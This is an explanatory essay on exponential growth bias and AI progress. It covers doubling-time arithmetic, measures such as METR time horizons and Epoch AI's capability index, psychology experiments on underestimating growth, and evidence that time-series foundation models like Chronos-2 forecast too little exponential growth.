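# Do people and AI systems recognise exponential growth in AI capabilities?

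## Doubling times, growth rates and the scales on which progress is measured

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period of time. Several measures of artificial intelligence (AI) have grown this way for years. For instance, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a frontier language model has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. People who extrapolate such growth by eye tend to draw a curve that is too straight, and so they expect too little growth. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. People can also expect too much, by extrapolating from a period of fast growth after it has ended or by seeing an exponential where there is none. Forecasters, AI companies, lawmakers and language models have all judged how fast AI is moving, and enough time has passed to check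 some of their judgements.

### The arithmetic of doubling

If a quantity starts at N0 and doubles every d months, then after t months it stands at

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

and d is its doubling time. Putting t = 12 gives the yearly growth factor, g = 2^(12/d). To go the other way, d = 12 × log 2 / log g.

Two doubling times come up often in arguments about AI. Both are for the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, puts the doubling time at about 7 months for the best models since 2019, which is 2^(12/7), or roughly 3.3-fold a year. For models released in 2024 and 2025, the online essay *METR Time Horizons* gives about 3.5 months. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so 3.5 months, or about 105 days, works out to 2^(365/105), or about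 11-fold a year (the essay rounds it to 10).

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 7 months reaches 3.3 after a year, a gain of 2.3. Someone who adds the same gain every year would expect a little over 12 after five years, but by then the quantity has doubled 60/7, or about 8.6, times and reached about 380. The linear forecast is exact after one year, which may be part of its appeal, but it is about half the true value after two years and too low by a factor of 30 after five.

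Small errors in the doubling time also compound over time. METR's unrounded figure is 196 days, which is closer to six and a half months than seven. Over five years, that gives about 640-fold growth instead of 380-fold.

People who mistake information that is L months old for the present underestimate the current level by a factor of 2^(L/d), where d is the doubling time in months. With a lag of one year, the factor is 3.3 at the 7-month doubling time and 11 at the 105-day one. So a person who correctly remembers that last year's best systems managed one-hour tasks should expect today's best to manage tasks of about three hours and twenty minutes at the slower rate, or eleven hours at the faster one. Even people who extrapolate without bias can make this error if they forget to extrapolate up to today. Language models are susceptible to it because each has a training cutoff, the date after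 which its training data contain little or nothing.

### Axes and the shapes of curves

On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. Exponential growth looks nearly flat for most of the chart and then rises steeply near the right-hand edge, whatever date the chart ends on. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Taking logarithms of the growth formula gives log2 N(t) = log2 N0 + t/d, which is a straight line with slope 1/d. A logarithmic axis is therefore much better for judging whether growth is exponential, though it is a poor guide to absolute size.

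Analysts often measure growth on a logarithmic axis in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI gives its trends as annual growth factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude a year. By its figures, training compute grows 5-fold a year, which means it doubles every 5.2 months and gains 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubles every nine months and gains 0.40 orders of magnitude a year.

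Growth may bend away from the straight line in either direction. An S-shaped curve (also called logistic or sigmoid) starts out nearly exponential, slows after an inflection point and levels off. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, start from the standard equation for it, which with M for the ceiling is

y′ = k × y × (1 − y/M).

The term in brackets slows growth as y approaches its ceiling, M. The growth rate is 99% of k when y is at 1% of the ceiling and 90% of k when y is at 10%. It falls to half of k only at the inflection point, where y is half the ceiling. Early data therefore determine k quite well but carry almost no information about M, and a little noise is enough to obscure even that. In real processes, the ceiling may be even harder to estimate. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of curves in which the ceiling has no effect on growth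 until y reaches half of it. Below that point, curves with different ceilings coincide exactly, so even an infinite number of perfect measurements could not distinguish them.

Forecasts that fit an S-shaped curve tend to put the inflection point too close to the present, according to Sandberg and colleagues. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) describes the same bias in the fitting itself: the curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure's constraints allow, and noisier data make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. A little over a year later, the count was already at least ten times that. The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a similar error in official projections for solar power, which repeatedly showed yearly installations levelling off when installations in fact kept growing at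 the same rate. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a related reason for not fitting an S-shaped curve to the group's measurements. METR had seen no sign of slowing, and small differences in early data can lead to very different ceilings.

None of this means that growth will continue. The same essay points out that the airspeed record climbed through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. The chip figures above also show a slowdown, with quarterly additions of AI computing power growing roughly sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year since. Extrapolating the 2023 rate for two years would have given 36-fold growth, while the later rate gives about 6-fold. For trends that nobody understands, the essay suggests assuming by default that they will last about as long again as they already have. If the AI trend is dated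 from 2019, that means about seven more years, with a 22% chance of less than two. This is better than assuming that growth is about to slow, but it depends on a rather arbitrary starting date and ignores whatever is known about money, chips and electricity.

In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps getting shorter. Suppose the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. In five years, the quantity completes 18 doublings and grows by a factor of more than 260,000, compared with about 380 if the doubling time stayed at 7 months. The doubling times add up to 70 months, so mathematically the quantity becomes infinite before the end of the sixth year. No physical quantity can do that, so a superexponential trend must also break at some point.

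Telling superexponential growth from a single change in the growth rate is about as hard as spotting an S-shaped curve early. METR's doubling times for the time horizon are 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, which might suggest steady acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight curves predicted later data on four measures of AI capability. Progress had sped up on all except a set of unusual programming problems. Two straight lines (on a logarithmic axis, for the time horizon) best described the other three measures, one for older models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer and first appeared in September 2024. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures.

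### Measures of AI progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is an input that outsiders can estimate reasonably well. Even so, Epoch AI's 90% interval for the yearly growth in training compute is 4-fold to 6-fold, which compounds over five years to a range of about 1,000-fold to about 7,800-fold.

Effective compute adjusts that figure for improvements in algorithms, which get more capability from each operation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Growth factors multiply, so fivefold growth in compute and a sixfold gain from algorithms make about 30-fold growth in effective compute, a doubling every two and a half months. The sixfold figure is uncertain, with a plausible range from no gain at all to 50-fold,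 depending on which family of models Ho and colleagues used to estimate how much capability extra compute adds.

Capability itself is harder. The usual instrument is a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a percentage score. A score cannot pass 100, and most benchmarks reach saturation, the point at which a test is too easy to tell the strongest systems apart, within years or even months. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by estimating a single capability score from results on many benchmarks. In the method behind it, which Ho and colleagues developed, each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and the fit looks for the values that best reproduce the recorded scores through

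score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The capability of the best models came out as a roughly straight line over time, rising by 0.55 units a year, although the method makes no use of dates. On the scale that Epoch AI now uses for the index, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models; among non-reasoning models the gain was 6 points a year.

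AI progress can be exponential even when the index rises in a straight line, because the index is close to a logarithmic measure of task length. Ho and colleagues matched their capability scores to METR's data and found a time horizon proportional to e^(3.69 × C), where C is the capability score, so a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6. The table below follows an imaginary series of models that improves at exactly this pace. The starting time horizon of one minute and the benchmark's slope of 3.69 were chosen for illustration.

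| Year | Capability minus benchmark difficulty | Benchmark score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.10 | 2% | 1 minute |
| 1 | −0.55 | 12% | 8 minutes |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 58 minutes |
| 3 | +0.55 | 88% | 7.3 hours |
| 4 | +1.10 | 98% | 56 hours |

All three columns describe the same models, but someone who follows the benchmark score sees a sudden rise in years two and three and then almost no change. Task length is multiplied by the same factor every year, and the capability score rises by the same number of points every year.

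Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, draws a more sceptical conclusion from this. Lewis argues that the straight plot of the index and the steeply rising plot of time horizons show the same progress on different axes, and that neither axis measures capability in equal units. If the time horizon did, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, two Anthropic models released less than three months apart, would be a bigger advance than everything before it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, provide statistical support for part of this argument. They reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They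 do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

Lewis's objection seems right but limited. It rules out statements such as "AI is now twice as capable", but it weakens forecasts about a named quantity much less, because they can turn out right or wrong regardless of how well that quantity measures intelligence.

### What counts as recognising growth

Recognising growth in a specific quantity can mean predicting its level at some date, its growth rate, or a change in that rate, or it can mean acting in time. A person can do some of these without the others. For example, someone with outdated information may know the growth rate but still get the level wrong.

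Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast that correctly assumed exponential growth but apparently underestimated its rate. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would grow from about 5 hours to about 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly faster than the long-run trend implied. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was uncertain how far off the forecast had been.

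Changes in growth rate are the hardest to detect early. In retrospect, Ho and colleagues place a break in April 2024, when growth in their capability score rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A straight line they fitted to data up to September 2024 still slightly underestimated scores for the following year. On simulated data, their method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of runs without acceleration. Such false alarms may be a good reason to wait for more data before announcing a change.

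Some forecasts also miss because the measure changes. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, largely because of new estimates for old models. A forecaster who had matched the old figures would have looked too cautious after the revision.

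Acting in time means allowing for growth during preparation, which the lag formula can also estimate. If a response takes T months to prepare and the doubling time is d months, the measured level will be 2^(T/d) times as high when the response is ready as when it was prompted. If the 105-day doubling time holds, a law or safety test that takes a year to prepare will apply to models with time horizons 11 times as long as when the work began. Epoch AI says large data centres take about two years to build. Training compute will grow another 25-fold in that time if it keeps to its present rate.

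## Experiments in which people extrapolate exponential growth

Psychologists have studied exponential growth bias since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to continue a series of numbers. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, appear to have published the first such experiment. Their participants saw five values of a growing quantity, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for five successive years, and estimated by intuition how large it would become if nothing stopped it. Each value in this series is about 2.7 times the last, so the quantity would reach about 22,000 after another five years, but most people guess far too low.

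Wagenaar and Sagaria found that a simple formula described the answers well. In the notation of later papers, a quantity starts at κ and grows at a rate ρ per period, and people believe that after t periods it will have reached

b(t) = ακ(1 + ρ)^(βt).

If α and β both equal 1, the belief is correct. A β below 1 means that people underestimate the exponent, as if less time were passing. An α above 1 represents a general willingness to name large numbers, which offsets some of the error but does not depend on how fast the series is growing.

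*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) reports that for most of Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs. With a β of 0.20 and an α of 1, someone who saw the series above would expect it to reach about 400, which is less than 2% of the right answer. A later critique, described below, gives some reason to doubt the exact values.

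In the earlier example of 380-fold growth over five years, someone with a β of 0.5 accounts for only half of the doublings and so expects about 19-fold growth, the square root of the true figure. Someone with a β of 0.20 expects about 3.3-fold growth over the five years, which is how much actually occurs in one year.

### Rising and falling series

To make exponential growth easier for ordinary people to follow, Timmers and Wagenaar tried inverting the statistics. Population growth, for example, becomes a fall in square miles per person, and inflation becomes a fall in the amount of petrol a dollar buys. The growth rate changes only in sign, so the numbers shrink towards zero.

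They gave 21 falling series to 35 students in Utrecht, allowing 30 seconds per series. Some students predicted the value five years later. Their median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, depending on the size of the starting numbers. The best quarter were about right, and the worst quarter did hardly better than people usually do with rising series. The other students predicted the year in which the series would reach a given level, and they were more accurate. The right answer was always 1980, and even the students three-quarters of the way down the ranking missed it by at most two years.

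Timmers and Wagenaar's explanation is that the visible part of a falling series already covers most of the decline. For someone who sees 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, the answer must be between 403 and zero. In the rising version, the answer is about 150 times the largest number shown. Timmers and Wagenaar compare this with an earlier finding by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 much better than 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 8, which is the same number, because the descending version starts with large products that give them a better idea of the size of the result.

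A second experiment, with graphs, gave a similar but weaker result. Each of 72 graphs showed the beginnings of one rising and one falling curve, and 27 students judged which would reach the edge of the graph first, although the two curves always reached it at the same point. In 67% of their judgements, the students chose the curve that was steep at first and then flattened, rather than the one that was about to become steep. This preference was strong for fast growth but absent for slow growth. People seem to judge growth mainly from the changes they have already seen, but the largest changes in a rising exponential always come after the data end.

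Some AI trends are already expressed as declines. For example, Ho and colleagues estimated how fast the computing power needed for a given capability falls. Timmers and Wagenaar's results suggest that people may grasp such a figure more easily than the same gain expressed as growth, although their experiments used only artificial series.

### Explanations for the error

A common explanation is that people extrapolate in a straight line, and this fits the results for rising series quite well. In the example above, the last yearly increase is 93, and adding 93 a year for five years gives 613. A β of 0.20 gives a similar answer, about 400, and both are below 3% of the true value. Rising series are therefore a poor way to tell whether people extrapolate in a straight line or misjudge the exponent.

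Falling series are more informative. A straight line through the last two values, 1,097 and 403, drops below zero within a year, so someone who extrapolated in a straight line would overestimate how fast the series falls. Timmers and Wagenaar's students mostly underestimated it, so they cannot have been extrapolating this way. Timmers and Wagenaar suggested that people do multiply but judge the multiplier partly from the differences between successive numbers, which are small at the start of a rising series.

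In *Perception of inflation*, Jones (1984) defended another explanation, first put forward by Jones in 1977, that people fit a polynomial (a sum of powers of time, such as a quadratic) to the data. If so, people who see more points should make higher forecasts, because the simplest polynomial through seven points contains higher powers than the simplest one through three and so rises faster.

Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, tested this prediction on 128 psychology students in Leiden. They showed the same stretch of growth, for instance from 3 to 148, with three, five or seven data points. The simplest polynomials through these points, extended over a second period of the same length, reach 737, 2,625 and 4,035, while the true value is about 8,100. But the students who saw three points gave answers about three times as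 high as those who saw seven.

Wagenaar and Timmers had expected this, because more points mean smaller steps, and people who judge growth by the size of the steps will then see less growth. But the fitted β was close to zero however many points the students saw, and only α changed. Seeing a few big jumps seems to have made the students feel that the answer must be large, without making them more sensitive to the growth rate. If the same holds for AI, people who follow every small model release may see less growth than people who compare the best models once a year. This is a guess based on classroom experiments that allowed 20 seconds per problem, but it would be easy to test.

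In *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, Keren (1984) replied to Jones that several studies had documented the underestimation well, but that the mental computation behind it was less clear. This still seems accurate.

Economists have mostly studied a simpler mistake, the neglect of compounding. In the model of Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, a person believes that only a share c of the interest on an investment earns further interest, while the rest piles up without growing. An amount P at an interest rate i then seems to reach, after t periods,

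P × [(1 + ci)^t + (1 − c)it].

With c at 1, the person is right. With c at 0, the person expects a straight line.

Levy and Tasoff had several objections to the older model. It predicts that people with a β below 1 will underestimate growth even after one period, before anything has compounded. It also cannot represent people who ignore compounding altogether. Finally, it predicts the wrong error for assets that lose value. An asset that loses 10% a year keeps 59% of its value after five years. A person with a β below 1 would expect it to keep more than that, while a person who ignores compounding would expect 50%. Levy and Tasoff's data fit the prediction for people who ignore compounding.

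This seems to contradict Timmers and Wagenaar, whose students expected falling series to fall too slowly, but the tasks differed. Levy and Tasoff stated the interest rates in their financial questions, so participants only had to apply them, and could easily multiply 10% by five instead of compounding it. Timmers and Wagenaar's students first had to work out the rate from the numbers. People may well both underestimate the rate when they infer it from data and fail to compound whatever rate they have.

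Levy and Tasoff estimated c for a representative sample of Americans, whom they paid for accurate answers. Participants answered online and could use a spreadsheet or financial calculator, or ask a friend. About a third ignored compounding entirely, the median person compounded roughly half of the interest, and 96% underestimated compound growth. The table below shows what the different beliefs would mean for a quantity that doubles every seven months, if people apply Levy and Tasoff's formula once a year and α in the older model is 1.

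| Belief | Expected growth over five years |
|---|---|
| Correct | 380-fold |
| Half of the growth compounds (c = 0.5) | 51-fold |
| Half of the exponent (β = 0.5) | 19-fold |
| Same gain every year (c = 0) | 12-fold |
| A fifth of the exponent (β = 0.2) | 3.3-fold |

These errors are all large, but they differ by more than a factor of ten. It is therefore much safer to say that people underestimate exponential growth than to give any particular correction factor.

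### Arithmetic, understanding and overconfidence

People may misjudge exponential growth because they don't understand it or because they can't do the arithmetic in their heads. To separate these explanations, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, asked the same people the same questions twice, first with only pen and paper and then with a pocket calculator. They attributed the errors that remained with the calculator to conceptual problems, such as not knowing which formula to use.

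The participants were second-year business students at a German university who had covered compound interest at length in their first year. The analysis includes 76 of them. Without a calculator, their median answer to questions about future values was 54% too low. For questions that involved working backwards from a future value to a present one, it was 41% too high, which also underestimates growth.

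The calculator helped far more on the simplest questions than on the hardest. The simplest asked for the future or present value of a single investment, and the share of answers within 10% of the truth rose from 11% without a calculator to 89% with one. For these students, then, the problem with simple growth was almost entirely arithmetic. The hardest questions involved several sums growing for different lengths of time, as in a savings plan with yearly contributions. On those, the share rose only from 2% to 10%.

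Forecasts of AI can involve both kinds of problem. Projecting a single trend is like the simplest questions. Working out the total computing power in use is more like the savings plan, because it means adding up the chips sold over many quarters, with sales growing each quarter. A person could get the yearly growth of chip sales right and still get the total wrong.

The students were also far too confident. Without a calculator, they gave their answers an average 37% chance of being within 10% of the truth, but only 8% were. Even with a calculator, they gave their answers to the hardest questions a 59% chance of being that close, but only 10% were.

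In a laboratory experiment, Levy and Tasoff found overconfidence by asking people what they would pay for the correct answer. Participants' errors cost them $13.94 on average, but they offered only $5.76 to avoid them. When Cordes and colleagues offered students a calculator for sale, the students bid more than it was worth. They bid €8.52 on average for help worth €7.04, and on the hardest questions they bid €8.65 for help worth €1.62. They may have overbid because they had to rate their confidence just before each bid, which could have made them notice their doubts. People rarely get such a prompt when they read a news story about AI, so outside the laboratory, failing to look for help is probably a more common mistake than overvaluing it.

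### Doubling times, graphs and teaching

People's estimates depend a good deal on how the growth rate is presented. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020) described an imaginary epidemic to students at Swiss universities, excluding those in mathematics, science and engineering. The country had 974 cases, and the students had to estimate without a calculator how many it would have after 30 days. One group read that cases grew by 26% a day, and the other that they doubled every three days, which is practically the same rate. The right answer was about a million.

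The median answer was 15,000 among students given the daily growth rate and 256,000 among those given the doubling time. In the first group, 90% of students answered too low, compared with 67% in the second. The second group probably did better because a doubling time makes the calculation easier. Thirty days contain ten doublings, which multiply a number by about a thousand. Even so, the median answer in that group was too low by a factor of four.

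At a slower growth rate of 9% a day, or a doubling every eight days, the right answer was about 13,000. The median answer was 5,000 when people saw the growth rate and 15,000 when they saw the doubling time. The doubling time therefore led to a slight overestimate, but one much closer to the right answer.

Schonger and Sele also asked how many cases the country would avoid by slowing the disease from the higher rate to the lower one. The correct answer is about 985,000, or nearly all of them. The median answer was 8,600 when the question used growth rates and 82,000 when it used doubling times. Many students' answers were even lower than the difference between their own forecasts for fast and slow growth. Students did better when asked instead how much time the slowdown would gain.

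If the time horizon of AI systems doubles every three and a half months instead of every seven, it grows about 145,000-fold in five years instead of 380-fold. People who underestimate the effect of slowing an epidemic may also underestimate the effect of such a speed-up.

The evidence on graphs is more mixed. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, but underestimated exponential trends when the data were noisy. The researchers found that a logarithmic axis, which straightens an exponential curve, could help. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for infection curves. But Romano and colleagues (2020) found that people had more trouble describing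 logarithmic graphs and making predictions from them than they did with linear ones. Menge and colleagues (2018) found that even professional ecologists interpreted graphs more accurately on linear axes.

Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suspected that the effect of a graph's scale depends on what people have to do with the graph. They showed 95 students in Lithuania made-up infection curves for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic, on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. The students had to read information from the graph, such as how many cases Spain had on a given day, and make predictions, such as whether Czech cases would go on to grow like those in Spain or those in Finland.

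People made more errors when reading values from the logarithmic axis, but more errors when making predictions from the linear one. The point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic axis is about 300, but someone who reads the axis as linear would say 550. On a linear axis, the early part of a large outbreak looks much like a small outbreak, which makes its growth hard to predict. This does not explain why Romano and colleagues found that logarithmic graphs made predictions worse as well. It would still be sensible to show the trend on a logarithmic graph and give the actual numbers in the text.

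A graph does not always help. Levy and Tasoff showed some participants a graph of $100 growing at the relevant interest rate, and the graph made no difference to their answers.

Teaching has worked in some experiments but not in others. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues gave their students a short lesson on reading the graphs, which reduced errors on both kinds of axis. The half who studied computer science did as well before the lesson as the half who studied foreign languages, but learned more from it. Mathematical training may therefore do less to improve people's intuition than to help them correct it quickly.

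Knowing about the bias does not seem to be enough to avoid it. Schonger and Sele asked their students how they thought the others had answered the question about fast growth. In the two groups, 83% and 91% expected the others to guess too low, but most of them had guessed too low themselves. Extrapolating in small steps has had mixed results. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments, people who extrapolated year by year used the same low multiplier at each step as people who made one large jump, but during the pandemic other researchers found that intermediate steps reduced the bias.

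### Experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic

For the first study in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers and colleagues asked Americans in March 2020 to estimate the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Cases were growing exponentially at the time, and the figures were in the news every day.

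The average estimates formed practically a straight line. The participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated growth over the period by 45.7%. They were estimating past figures, so the error cannot have come from a reasonable hope that the epidemic would slow down. The high early guesses partly offset the low later ones, so someone who looked only at the average over the five days could have missed the error. A forecast that started from the participants' estimate of the present level would have begun too low, even with the right growth rate.

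Lammers and colleagues then corrected such misperceptions, and people who received the correction supported social distancing more. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the experiment with German students in November 2020. They chose students because they seemed especially unlikely to show the bias, but after more than half a year of news about exponential growth, the bias was still about as strong as in the American sample. One simple educational intervention reduced it, and students who received such an intervention also approved more of restrictions on contact. Both results concern approval rather than behaviour, and neither shows how long the effect lasts.

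The pandemic also exposes a weakness of the laboratory tasks. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that the process would continue unhindered, so every low answer was an error. Real epidemics slow down as people change their behaviour and become immune. Someone who predicted fewer cases in March 2020 than the current growth rate implied might have had a good reason or might have been unable to calculate compound growth, and we cannot tell which from the forecast alone. Similarly, a low forecast about AI can come from exponential growth bias or from a considered view that money or electricity will run short.

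### The critique of an early study

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, examined a seminal study of how well laypeople extrapolate exponential growth and judged it "seriously flawed", although researchers were citing it more and more. The study appears to be Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), which later work usually treats as the starting point. Hamann also criticised the field for repeating the study's errors for decades without checking them.

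Excluding that paper would remove the estimates of 0.20 and 0.04 for β and the finding that people with more mathematics or more experience of growth did no better. Neither loss would matter much. Wagenaar's later experiments gave values of β from about zero to nearly 0.9, depending on the task, so β is not a constant of human judgement. Wagenaar and Timmers also found very low values for rising series with new participants, but they used the same model and similar problems, so their result is not fully independent.

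The experiments by Levy and Tasoff, Cordes and colleagues, and Schonger and Sele are more useful as a check. Other researchers ran them, asked participants about interest rates or infections instead of bare series of numbers, and compared each answer with a correct value that anyone can compute. Lammers and colleagues compared their participants' estimates with actual case counts. None of these studies depends on the 1975 data, and participants underestimated exponential growth in all of them, though the size of the error varies widely between studies.

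### Experts with data and software

People who forecast AI progress professionally usually have more than 20 seconds and can use a calculator. A spreadsheet makes it easy to compound a known growth rate, and Cordes and colleagues' results suggest that this alone removes most of the error on simple problems, at least for people with some training. The estimates from the short tasks are therefore very weak evidence of how far off a careful, quantitative forecast will be.

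Expertise does not fully prevent the bias, however. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a systematic review, cites studies that found it among people with an advanced education in mathematics. People also do not always use tools that could help them. A third of Levy and Tasoff's participants ignored compounding although they had money at stake and could use any calculator they liked. Experts who would never extrapolate a chart by eye in a paper may still do so in a meeting, or when deciding whether a result is surprising enough to investigate.

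The laboratory tasks also leave out most of what makes forecasting hard. Participants usually get a clean exponential series and are told that the growth will continue. AI forecasters have noisy data, and must choose a period from which to estimate the growth rate and judge whether that rate will last. Cotra's forecast for 2026, for example, seems to have assumed the wrong growth rate rather than compounded it incorrectly. Forecasting software, which has no intuitions about growth, can produce a similar underestimate. A low forecast by an expert is therefore weak evidence of exponential growth bias, and the only good way to find out how well professionals forecast AI is to compare their forecasts with what happened.

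## Forecasting models tested on exponential series

A time-series foundation model is a neural network that can forecast almost any numerical series. Its developers train it on a very large collection of series, such as sales, traffic and electricity use. A user can then enter the beginning of a new series and get a continuation without further fitting, whereas older statistical methods require the user to fit a separate model to each series.

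Amazon's Chronos-2 is one of the best-known foundation models for forecasting. It accepts up to 8,192 past values and forecasts up to 1,024 future ones, with a range of likely values for each. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) found in *Chronos-2* that it was more accurate on average than statistical methods and rival foundation models on a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks. It also did better than a combined forecast from specialist epidemiological and statistical models when predicting respiratory infections in 31 European countries more than a week ahead. However, a good average over many tasks can hide a consistent failure on one kind of series.

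### A test with simple series

In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures with a benchmark called SimpleTimeBench. It generates series from 28 processes. Four are trends (constant, linear, staircase and exponential), nine are periodic, nine are pure noise and six are other random processes, such as random walks. In each test, a model saw 208 values and forecast the next 48. The trends should be easy to forecast, because simple regression can continue them.

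Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested Chronos-2, Salesforce's Moirai and Datadog's Toto on exponential series. All three forecast too little growth, which the researchers call an "anti-exponential bias".

They used two diagnostic measures. The first, a measure of mean reversion, is the share of forecast values that miss on the side of the series' past average. On a rising series, these are the forecasts that are too low. The ideal is 0.5, which means that forecasts miss equally often in both directions. The second, the volatility ratio, is

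average step-to-step change in the actual series / average step-to-step change in the forecast.

The ideal value is 1, and a higher value means the forecast moves too little. Even a good forecast is smoother than the series when the data are noisy, but it should not be smoother when the series is a trend or a regular wave.

| Measure | Ideal | Chronos-2 | Toto | Moirai | Chronos-2, exponential series only |
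|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reversion | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Volatility ratio | 1 | 1.90 | 1.88 | 2.20 | 1.90 |

The figures for the three models are averages over trend and periodic tasks, not over exponential series alone. Oddly, Chronos-2's average volatility ratio equals its ratio on exponential series, although its ratio on sawtooth waves, for example, was 1.00. Ghoroghchian and colleagues may have reported the exponential figures as averages by mistake.

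The mean-reversion measure can also mislead, because it counts misses regardless of their size. Chronos-2 scored worse on linear trends (0.98) than on exponential ones (0.92) because its linear forecasts were nearly always slightly too low. But they had only about 1% of the error of a forecast that always predicts the past average.

The errors on exponential series were large. Chronos-2 had a volatility ratio of 1.90, which means it forecast only about half of the actual growth, because the step-to-step changes in a series that only rises add up to its total rise. Its error was still smaller than that of a flat line at the last known value, at 37% of the flat line's error.

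These two figures are close to what straight-line extrapolation would give. If a series grows 3.2-fold over the 48 steps, a straight line that continues the series' latest slope has a volatility ratio of 1.9 and an error 35% as large as the flat line's. Chronos-2's error is therefore about as large as that of a person who extends exponentials in a straight line. This does not prove that Chronos-2 does the same, because the benchmark's series presumably grow at various rates.

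In another test, the models also received an exact copy of each series shifted 48 steps ahead, so it contained all the values they had to forecast. Chronos-2's volatility ratio on exponential series improved only from 1.90 to 1.57. The models made little use of such copies on other series too, so this weakness is probably separate from the anti-exponential bias.

### Training data and the rescaling of inputs

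Amazon researchers Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) had already reported in *Chronos* that the first version of the model continued a linear trend accurately but "struggles with the exponential trend". They suspected that the training data contained too few exponential trends. The same explanation is plausible for later models. Much of Chronos-2's training data is synthetic, and the generators that its developers describe mainly combine trends, seasonal patterns and random variation.

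A second possible cause is rescaling. A shop's sales and a country's electricity use differ enormously in size, so foundation models convert each series to a common scale before processing it. The first Chronos divided every value by the average absolute value of the known part of the series, then sorted the results into bins that ran from −15 to 15. It therefore could not forecast anything above 15 times that average.

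This limit seriously restricts forecasts of exponential growth. If a series has doubled ten times, with many measurements per doubling, its latest value is about 6.9 times its average. The highest possible forecast is then only 2.2 times the latest value, or 1.1 further doublings. For a quantity that doubles every seven months, the model's forecasts would hit this ceiling after about eight months, even if they were perfectly accurate until then.

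Newer models do not necessarily have this ceiling. Chronos-Bolt, a faster successor to the first Chronos, subtracts the average of the known values and divides by their standard deviation, according to *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026). The ratio between successive values is then no longer constant, but an exponential series remains recognisable because each increase is still larger than the previous one by the same factor. However, future values end up far outside the usual range. In the example of ten doublings, the latest value is 3.8 standard deviations above the average, and after two more doublings the series is 17 standard deviations above it. A network that rarely had to output such large numbers in training may well produce smaller ones.

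How developers score forecasts during training could also contribute. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, found that models trained to minimise the numerical distance between forecast and outcome produce forecasts that tend towards an average of the possible outcomes. Models trained to pick the bin containing the outcome, as the first Chronos was, do this much less. But the first Chronos also forecast exponentials poorly, so scoring cannot be the whole explanation.

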